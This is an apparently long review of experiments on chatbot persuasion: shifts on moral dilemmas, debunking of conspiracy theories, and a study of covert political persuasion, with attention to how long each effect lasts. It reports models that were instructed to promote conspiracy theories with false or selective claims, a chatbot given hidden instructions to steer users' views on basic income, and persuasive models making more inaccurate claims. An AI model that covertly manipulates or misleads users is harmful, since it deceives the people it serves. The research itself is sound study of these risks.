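Memory's contribution could be smaller or larger than that. Some people in the 1990 study would have repeated their answers because they still held the same opinion, so 40% is too high an estimate of the effect of memory. But a verdict on smothering a baby, reached after an argument with a chatbot, is probably easier to remember than a tick on a questionnaire. Participants had also answered every dilemma alone in the first session, and remembering those answers would have pulled them back towards their original judgments.

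Changing the surface details of the dilemmas would have made them harder to recognize. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had people judge six sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and changed the characters' names between the first two sessions. A stronger remedy would be to add dilemmas at the follow-up that participants had never discussed. Participants could not answer these by repeating any of the 20 verdicts they remembered, but if they had come to care more about outcomes, they should still judge the new cases differently. In the second study, participants did answer new questions, about policies, but they did so straight after the discussions. Lyu and colleagues therefore tested persistence only on cases the chatbot had discussed, and spillover only on the same day.

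The first study also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the lasting difference came from each chatbot. By the follow-up, utilitarian inclination had risen by 0.68 in the utilitarian chatbot's group and fallen by 0.15 in the deontological chatbot's group. If it would have risen by 0.20 in people who only answered the dilemmas three times, the utilitarian chatbot's lasting effect would be 0.48 and the deontological chatbot's would be −0.35, more than twice the observed fall.

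Such drift would help explain a mismatch between the two studies. The deontological chatbot lowered utilitarian inclination by only 0.16 compared with participants' own earlier answers in the first study, but by 0.60 compared with the control group in the second. Differences between the samples, or chance, could also explain the mismatch.

People's answers to these dilemmas are unstable even without a chatbot. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 49% of ratings changed between the first two sessions and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. These changes tended not to last, and people who had reversed a judgment once were more likely to do so again. This instability adds noise to both chatbot groups, but it doesn't explain the gap that Lyu and colleagues measured between them after two weeks. Memory may have contributed to that gap.

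Dropout is a smaller concern. Of the 160 people who started the first study, 34 (21%) didn't finish all three sessions. If people who disliked being lectured by a chatbot were more likely to leave, those who stayed would be easier to persuade. The two groups had nearly identical scores before the chatbot, but they could still have differed in how persuadable they were. Even if everyone missing from the analysis would have shown no shift, the follow-up gaps would still be substantial, shrinking from 0.53 to about 0.41 and from 0.73 to about 0.57.

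### Other follow-ups on moral questions

Teng and colleagues, whose Hong Kong participants rated the immorality of everyday events, also found that most of the shift remained after two weeks. Participants talked for five minutes with Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Among the 26 people for whom the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. As in the first study by Lyu and colleagues, participants rated the same events each time, so memory could have helped preserve these shifts too.

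They also asked how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, which the chatbot had not been told to influence. Punishment ratings moved modestly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversations, but overall this effect had disappeared two weeks later. When the researchers analysed each direction separately, ratings rose only where the chatbot had argued for strictness, and only at the follow-up. People's views of how wrong an act is can therefore shift for two weeks without a consistent change in how severely they think it should be punished. This is a reason for caution about the policy results, where the new question was less closely related to the dilemmas.

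The longest follow-up is in a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025). Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, using utilitarian arguments, deontological arguments, emotional appeals or stories, depending on the group. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view, to check whether reflection alone would change people's minds. All four kinds of argument increased support at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. After seven weeks, only the change from stories was still detectable. After 18 weeks, there was still a shift when Sheen combined the four groups.

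These results don't establish that stories have the longest-lasting effect. The number of participants fell from 632 to 449 by the seventh week, leaving about 90 in each group if they dropped out evenly, so a modest effect could easily have been missed in some groups but not others. By the eighteenth week, only 350 participants were left. But a shift that lasts four months is harder to attribute to memory of an earlier rating, because Rettig and Struminskaya's respondents could recall little after the same length of time.

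In a second experiment in the thesis, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitude more, but how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to the change. This is only a correlation, and people who were persuaded may have found the conversation more memorable. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that attitudes last because people have absorbed the reasons.

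Some shifts fade faster. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. The chatbot tailored its arguments to each person's moral values, stressing fairness to some people and respect for authority to others. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but the gains had shrunk substantially after one week.

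Both teams used GPT-4o, so the model doesn't explain why these effects faded faster than the effects on the dilemmas. These conversations were much shorter, with about six exchanges compared with 49. The topic may matter as well. Crabtree and colleagues collected their data in the United States in November 2024, when participants would have heard about transgender rights from politicians, friends and the news, and anything they heard could have pulled them back towards their earlier opinion. A shift on whether to smother a baby to save a village could last for weeks mainly because people rarely hear counterarguments on that question in ordinary life.

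## Dialogues that lowered conspiracy beliefs for two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, lowered Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about 20%. Their belief was still lower two months later. Psychologists have long regarded conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that the moon landing was faked, as unusually hard to change.

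Science, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about the study's data in June 2026, though the main result appears to hold. Later experiments suggest that the model persuaded people mainly by giving them evidence about the particular claims they believed. This limits what we can infer about moral advice, because a moral dilemma may involve no disputed facts.

### Arguing with the believer's own evidence

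In January 2024, 774 people each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in one sentence. Participants then rated their sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain, and the researchers kept only those who rated it at least 50.

The model then tried to talk a randomly chosen 60% of participants out of their theories. It had each person's description, evidence and rating, so it could answer the reasons they had given. The exchange lasted three rounds, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The other participants talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

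Belief fell by 21.4% among people whose theory the model had disputed and by 1.0% in the control group. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale (d = 1.15). The researchers repeated the experiment in February and March with 1,553 people. This time belief fell by 19.4%, compared with 2.9% in the control group, and the difference between the groups was 12.3 points (d = 0.79).

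Those values of d are large partly because everyone started in the upper half of the scale. A shift of 16.8 points with a d of 1.15 implies a standard deviation of only about 15 points.

In the January experiment, nearly three-quarters of those who had discussed their theory still thought it at least as likely to be true as false, although many were less sure of it. The other 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The conversation had less effect on people who cared more about their theory. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points, with a margin of error almost as large.

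### Ten days and two months later

Costello and colleagues asked the January participants to rate their theory again after ten days, when 631 responded, and after two months, when 529 did. Belief had not changed detectably since the end of the conversation at either follow-up. The two-month estimate has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a large rebound is unlikely, at least among the people who came back.

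Nearly a third of participants didn't complete the two-month follow-up. They had started with about the same level of belief as those who did, but the conversation may not have persuaded them equally. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the average effect would still have been about 11 points (68% of 16.8).

Participants rated the same sentence each time, but memory of their earlier answers is less likely to have affected their ratings after two months than after the two weeks in the experiments on moral dilemmas.

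Beliefs that the conversation never touched are a better check, because participants couldn't have changed those ratings by remembering what they had told the chatbot about their own theory. In the January experiment, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Excluding any that matched the theory a person had discussed, average belief fell by 3.1 points after the debunking conversations and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, average belief in the debunking group was still 2.5 points below where it had started.

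The spillover was larger for theories that participants had endorsed beforehand. Belief in these fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group. The control group's drop was probably regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected ratings above 50. The gap between the groups was 5.3 points at two months.

### Checking what the model told people

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to check whether the model had persuaded people with invented facts. The fact-checker examined 128 claims from example conversations covering 11 common types of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. If the claims were a random sample, finding no false ones would suggest that fewer than about 3% of all the model's claims were false. The researchers chose the conversations as representative examples, so that figure is only a rough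 guide.

A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Ideally the model would not have talked them out of believing it. There were too few of these participants to tell whether their belief changed. The estimate was a rise, but the plausible range runs from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52.

### The correction

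Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 June, covered Science's editorial expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a journal looks into them. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary for the journal's publisher, Phelan writes that the article's rules for screening participants did not match those in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset.

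After learning that some of their published values were hard to reproduce, the researchers investigated and reported the problems to *Science*. They supplied a corrected analysis, which they said matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch, "None of the findings or conclusions will change" (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

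Some of the inconsistencies are visible in the accepted manuscript. The abstract gives 2,190 conspiracy believers, but the samples in the methods section add up to 2,327. The reported dropout rate at ten days, just under 16%, implies that about 748 people took part in January, but the rate at two months implies 774.

On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). It contains 2,094 screened participants, 748 from the January experiment and 1,346 from the later one. The primary analyses use the 2,044 with complete ratings before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above, such as the drops of 16.8 and 12.3 points, come from the original analysis and may differ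 slightly from the corrected values. As of early December 2026, *Science* appears not to have published a correction.

The errors are less worrying because other researchers have also found the effect. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments. Other experiments have found drops of roughly 7 to 15 points, though Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on most of those.

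### Removing one ingredient at a time

Unlike ordinary corrections, the original conversations were long, polite, tailored to the person, full of facts, and held with a machine that some people might consider neutral. To find out which of these features mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested eight versions of the procedure with GPT-4 in *Just the Facts*. The experiment had 1,290 participants according to the November 2026 version of the paper, and 1,297 according to an earlier draft.

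| What the researchers changed | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The model had to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| The model had to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants thought of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The statement they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
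| They rated their belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and argument clearly weakened the effect. The model still told participants that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling to persuade them. It often asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

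The other differences in the table are too small to interpret. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more from the standard version, which is over half the standard effect. So the results show that a chatbot can persuade people without seeming neutral or writing at length, but either quality might still help somewhat.

The last row also doesn't isolate facts as precisely as the paper's title suggests, because the researchers removed citations, logical objections and alternative explanations along with the facts, and the model told stories instead. Their analysis of the conversations offers some further support, since belief fell more where the model relied more on evidence or cited more sources, while storytelling and rapport made no clear difference. This is a correlation, though, and another language model scored the conversations.

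Participants who had become less certain mostly credited the facts and logic when the researchers asked what had persuaded them. They may have been wrong about which part of the conversation changed their minds, since many of the people who read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem misjudged whether it had influenced them at all.

A further experiment with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's theory, and by 1.4 after an unrelated conversation. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%. One good answer can therefore produce most of the effect, whereas a chatbot that asks believers questions would depend much more on their replies.

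*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of tailoring a chatbot's argument, in a study of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. One chatbot tailored its argument to the information behind the person's claim, and the other to the person's values. Both also checked the claim against the facts, and both lowered belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The two chatbots' effects did not differ significantly.

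### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

If people gave up their theories because they defer to machines, the effect should shrink when they think they are talking to a human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though GPT-4o wrote all the replies. The label made no detectable difference to how much the dialogues reduced belief.

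Of the participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% described the other party in ways that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A bigger weakness is that more than 40% of participants in each group dropped out, with a somewhat higher rate in the expert group, although the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

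In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), none of whom were on the original team, tested whether chatbots could reduce belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.1 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by almost twice as much when they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Participants also considered the supposed human more neutral.

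The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the team excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the human-label group, who doubted that they had talked to a human. People who reject an argument may be quicker to suspect its source. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average drop with the human label would be about nine points, not much more than with the AI label. Even then, the human label would not have made the conversations less persuasive, so deference to machines can't be the main reason they work.

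Trust in AI seems to increase the effect slightly. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that the effect was about two points larger for each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale. People with fairly low trust still shifted by nearly 11 points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* adds that suspicion of a political agenda can make a chatbot less convincing. These results fit the modest effect of naming ChatGPT as the adviser in the trolley experiments.

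### Antisemitic theories after a month

Conspiracy theories about Jews are a harder test because they often go with hostility towards a whole group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied them in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025, they recruited 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Some discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which tried to debunk it. Others discussed working from home, and a third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no argument against it.

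The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. The bare statement therefore accounts for only about four of the 13 points, though it would have been just as likely as the debunking conversation to make people give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Five to six weeks later, 896 participants returned for the follow-up. In the debunking group, average belief had been 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so about 80% of the drop remained. The researchers' preferred estimate of persistence is much lower, at 49%. It comes from a regression that uses the change in each person's belief during the experiment to predict the change from their starting point to the follow-up. A coefficient of 1 would mean that people kept all of the immediate change,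 and 0 that they kept none.

The two figures differ mainly because belief in the control group also declined over the month, so some of the drop that remained in the debunking group would probably have happened anyway. The 49% isn't a direct estimate of the chatbot's lasting effect either, because nobody randomly assigned people to change their minds by a particular amount. In a simple comparison at the follow-up, people who had discussed their theory still had lower belief than the control group. The effect therefore lasted, but these results don't show that it stayed at full strength.

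Rabb and colleagues also asked participants how favourably they saw Jews. On average, the debunking conversation made no significant difference. Among the 266 people who started out unfavourable, it raised ratings by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the unrelated conversation. The regression suggests that about half of this increase persisted, but a simple comparison of the groups after a month showed no significant difference in attitudes. People can apparently stop believing a false claim about a group without changing how they see the group.

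### Debunking when few facts are known

If chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs mainly by presenting evidence, they should be less effective when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Of the 789 participants, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the event. The researchers assigned them to a debunking conversation with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an argument about cats and dogs, or a list of 15 facts about the shooting with links to news reports.

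The conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points compared with the argument about pets and by 5.6 compared with the list. The team repeated the experiment with a newer Gemini model and 1,042 believers after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. This time the conversation lowered belief by 7.5 and 6.5 points, respectively. So in both experiments, reading the list of facts lowered belief by only about one point.

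These results qualify the conclusion that facts are what persuade people. The list contained relevant, accurate facts but hardly changed anyone's beliefs, whereas a single tailored message kept most of the effect of a full conversation. People seem to need facts that bear on their own reasons for believing, and an explanation of why those facts matter. For example, someone who suspects a cover-up because of one odd detail in a video won't find that detail explained in a list of 15 general points.

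When discussing conspiracy theories about the assassination attempt on Trump, the chatbot relied less on evidence than chatbots had with older theories, and more on the point that unanswered questions aren't proof of a plot. Belief fell by about seven points, less than in the original study. This may be because such arguments help less than hard evidence, but the model, participants and theories also differed between the two studies.

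In 34 conversations, the model also wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because he was killed after it was trained. Excluding these conversations made little difference to the immediate results.

The follow-ups tested whether people had become more sceptical in general by asking about new events rather than the original belief. Two months after the attempt on Trump, a second gunman was found near him. Among the 270 believers who answered questions about this incident, those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the chatbot had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer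 statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned. The long-term benefit for general scepticism is therefore doubtful.

### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

All of these chatbots argued for the position that the evidence supports. They may have succeeded because true conclusions are easier to defend, or just because language models are good at making a case. To separate these explanations, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 participants each named a theory they were unsure about, so their beliefs started near the middle of the scale and had room to move either way.

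The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with most safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. According to an automated fact-check, about nine in ten of the theories were false, as were 23% of the main factual claims that standard GPT-4o made in their favour. Participants in the first two experiments still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

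The chatbot was more persuasive in one respect when it argued for the truth, because it produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory mostly produced smaller changes, so people may have concluded that it had some truth to it without fully accepting it.

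Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. The effect fell partly because in 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as directed, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could mislead without lying by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The professional fact-check in the original study would not have caught this, because it rated claims one at a time.

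In the last experiment, the researchers told four leading models from early 2026 to argue for a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points.

After each conversation in which a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points more sceptical than they were at the start. Correcting the claims was responsible, but it means the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, or whether they would have persisted for two months as the effects of debunking did.

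### How far this carries over to moral judgment

Someone might think the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave where there is no wind. A chatbot can reply that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. This fact is new to many people, anyone can check it, and it removes a reason for the belief. A chatbot has no such fact to offer in the footbridge case, where two people can accept everything in the story and still disagree about what to do.

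The conversations contained very little moral argument. In *Just the Facts*, moral or political claims made up 6.2% of the model's assertions in the experiment with eight versions and 1.7% in the one with GPT-5.2. These shares are probably too low, because the researchers counted factual claims and left out plain opinions. Even so, the conversations were mostly about what had happened, so people's responses to them are poor evidence of how they would respond to an argument for or against killing.

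Telling believers in antisemitic conspiracy theories that they were wrong, without explaining why, lowered their belief less than a third as much as the full conversation did. But in the footbridge dilemma, Krügel and colleagues found that a bare recommendation moved people about as much as one with an argument. This difference would make sense if people already know the arguments about the footbridge but have never heard the ones against their conspiracy theory.

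The contrast may also have arisen because the conspiracy believers had just committed themselves to a view and written down their evidence for it, while the people reading about the footbridge had not yet given an answer. Someone without a settled view may follow advice given without reasons on a factual question too. Researchers could test this by giving the same people advice on both moral and factual questions, with and without reasons, and asking the questions again after two months.

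The debunking results are more relevant to moral questions that involve disputed facts, as many real ones do. Suppose two parents think it would be wrong to vaccinate their child. One believes the vaccine contains a tracking device, so a chatbot that corrects this belief may also change that parent's moral judgment. The other thinks nobody should undergo a medical procedure before they are old enough to consent, and the same correction would not change that parent's judgment.

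Correcting a false belief may not change a moral attitude, even when the attitude seems to rest on that belief. Rabb and colleagues found no average improvement in how people saw Jews, though views did improve among those who had been unfavourable. In the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues lowered belief in a conspiracy without changing support for political violence, but that support was already so low that it had little room to fall. Sometimes people may adopt a conspiracy theory because it suits how they already feel.

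The two kinds of belief differ less clearly in how long the shifts last. Shifts on moral dilemmas also lasted two weeks, with no facts to sustain them, and nobody has followed the same people for two months on both. But a lasting shift is easier to welcome when it's about a conspiracy theory, because there is independent evidence that people ended up closer to the truth. Lyu and colleagues programmed two chatbots that pushed people's moral judgments in opposite directions. No fact-checker could say which group had improved, because even if moral questions have correct answers, people don't agree on how to check them.

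It also means that a safeguard against false conspiracy theories would do little for moral advice. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its case for those theories because most of the available facts were against them. But a chatbot can use only true statements to argue either for pushing the man off the bridge, because five people will otherwise die, or against it, because he has done nothing wrong and doesn't want to die.

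## Open and covert persuasion on political questions

Political questions mix facts with values, so they fall between conspiracy theories and moral dilemmas. For example, a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone) raises the largely factual question of whether it would make people work less, and the moral question of whether everyone deserves enough to live on, even if they choose not to work. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on this policy during ordinary use. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

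### A chatbot with hidden instructions

The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their position on basic income. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the chatbot without this instruction.

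The default model was DeepSeek V3.2. Participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5, but only 28% did during the eight weeks. Everyone could earn $4 a week by holding at least ten conversations on any subject.

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, chatted with a separate chatbot, and answered the questions again. This chatbot openly argued against the participant's view in the group of 632 and talked about autumn with everyone else. The estimate for covert persuasion therefore comes from answers given before this chat, at the end of the eight weeks, and the estimate for open persuasion from answers given minutes after the argument.

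Covert persuasion moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The percentage figures come from a single question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, which Velez and colleagues treated as a vote for or against. On that question, the plausible range for the covert effect runs from 1.6 points away from the chatbot's side to 3.7 points towards it, so the 1-point effect may well be zero. Seven weekly surveys during the study also found no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up.

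### How much persuasion people received

People in the covert group held about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in roughly two of them. The chatbot clearly argued for its assigned side in only about half of those. The subject never came up for 40% of the group.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone to encounter it. When only a third had done so after five weeks, they added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. Exposure then almost doubled in three weeks. The hidden instruction was active for eight weeks, but a typical participant's experience was closer to one or two passing remarks.

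The chatbot also argued for basic income more readily than against it. People it was meant to persuade to support the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people it was meant to persuade to oppose it. When the chatbot argued against basic income, it often conceded the policy's benefits first.

### Did people notice?

The researchers did not report what share of people noticed the covert persuasion, but they asked participants how far they agreed that the service felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them. On five-point scales, the covert group's average answers were 0.12 and 0.13 points higher than the control group's. If noticing the attempt to persuade raised a person's second answer by one point, about 13 in 100 people noticed it; if it raised the answer by two points, six or seven in 100 did. The open conversation was far more obvious.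 It raised the rating for trying to persuade by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the covert instruction.

People in the covert group trusted the service as much as the others and used it about as often, but they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They may have been more alert than ordinary users, because the consent form warned all participants that they might encounter persuasive information.

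People can notice that a chatbot is biased without noticing that it has changed their minds. Krügel and colleagues found that many people underestimated the influence of ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem, but these bias ratings can't show whether the covert chatbot's users did too. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert chatbot did some of each, because users could inspect its arguments but couldn't see why they kept favoring one side.

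### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

In a test before the main experiment, a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, so weak models are not the explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared language models with campaign advertisements and also found Claude models to be the most persuasive of the models tested.

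*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps: receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments more or less guarantee that participants receive the message. The basic income experiment didn't, and its data allow a rough estimate of how much that mattered.

| Who the estimate covers | Shift (standard deviations) |
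|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
| People the covert chatbot actually argued with | 0.068 |
| The same, if an opening for the subject arose in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| People who had the open conversation | 0.36 |

The second row corrects for low exposure. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only the people who heard an argument because of it, its effect on them was about twice the group average, and low exposure accounts for a factor of two in a tenfold gap.

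Timing may account for another factor of two. The effect was larger among participants whose messages happened to give the chatbot an opening shortly before the final survey. The estimate falls to 0.087 when it includes participants with an opening at any time in the last week. This evidence is weaker because the researchers looked for the pattern afterwards and didn't randomly assign people to have recent openings.

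That leaves the difference between 0.14 and 0.36, which probably has to do with what the conversations were like. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one. Length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited a model to about 50 words per message and human writing speed, its effect on political attitudes fell only from roughly 14 points to 10. That model still spent the whole conversation on the issue, whereas a remark about basic income at the end of an answer about a household budget is easy to skim past.

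Velez and colleagues never varied covertness separately, so these results don't isolate its effect. To do that, they would have needed a chatbot that made the same brief remarks but announced its purpose, or one that hid its purpose through a full conversation on the subject. They ran a pilot close to the second design in July, asking participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the brief covert remarks about basic income, although its purpose was just as hidden.

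Hidden persuasion also worked in the Hong Kong experiment, in which people judged how immoral everyday events were. Teng and colleagues had told their chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach and not to say which way it was pushing. Chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories did nearly as well when people knew the chatbot would try to change their minds. Neither hiding nor admitting the purpose seems to weaken an argument much. Secrecy has more effect on how much a chatbot can argue, because it can't raise a subject often or stay on it for long without arousing suspicion.

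### How much remains after a month

Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how long political persuasion lasts. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model for nine minutes on average. In the first experiment, the researchers asked some participants to rate the statement again a month later.

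| GPT-4o's method | Shift straight after (points) | Shift after one month (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first set | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Conversation, second set | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| One written message of 200 words | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

The conversation shifted people's views more than the written message did at first, but a month later Hackenburg and colleagues found almost the same shift from both. The part that faded seems to have been the extra persuasion from talking to the model. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at a similar rate, it would shrink from 21 points to about eight in a month, still well above the covert effect.

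The share of the effect that lasts isn't always a third to two-fifths. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with expert humans, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up, about 14% of its original size. In the social media pilot, the effect dropped from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.06 after eight, and was no longer detectable after nine. Conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, showed no detectable rebound after two months. People who change their minds about a political issue may soon hear the other side again, as with transgender rights.

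### Persuasive models made more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight strategies. Supplying as much information as possible was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A search-enabled version of GPT-4o checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under its other strategies. The March 2025 version was also about three points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its claims were about 13 percentage points less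 accurate.

In the most persuasive conversations, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and roughly 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims in each of the most persuasive conversations, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims may not be what made the models persuasive. Across the experiments, models that made more claims were more persuasive, but once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no clear difference. Telling one model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation for the errors is that a model told to produce many facts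 runs out of accurate ones, but the person talking to it is given false information whether or not the errors add to its persuasiveness.

### Did moral issues move less?

Velez and colleagues tested only basic income, so their experiments don't show whether the results would hold for more obviously moral issues, such as abortion. They chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. Abortion appeared in 0.04% of conversations on their service, so a covert campaign about it would have reached almost no one.

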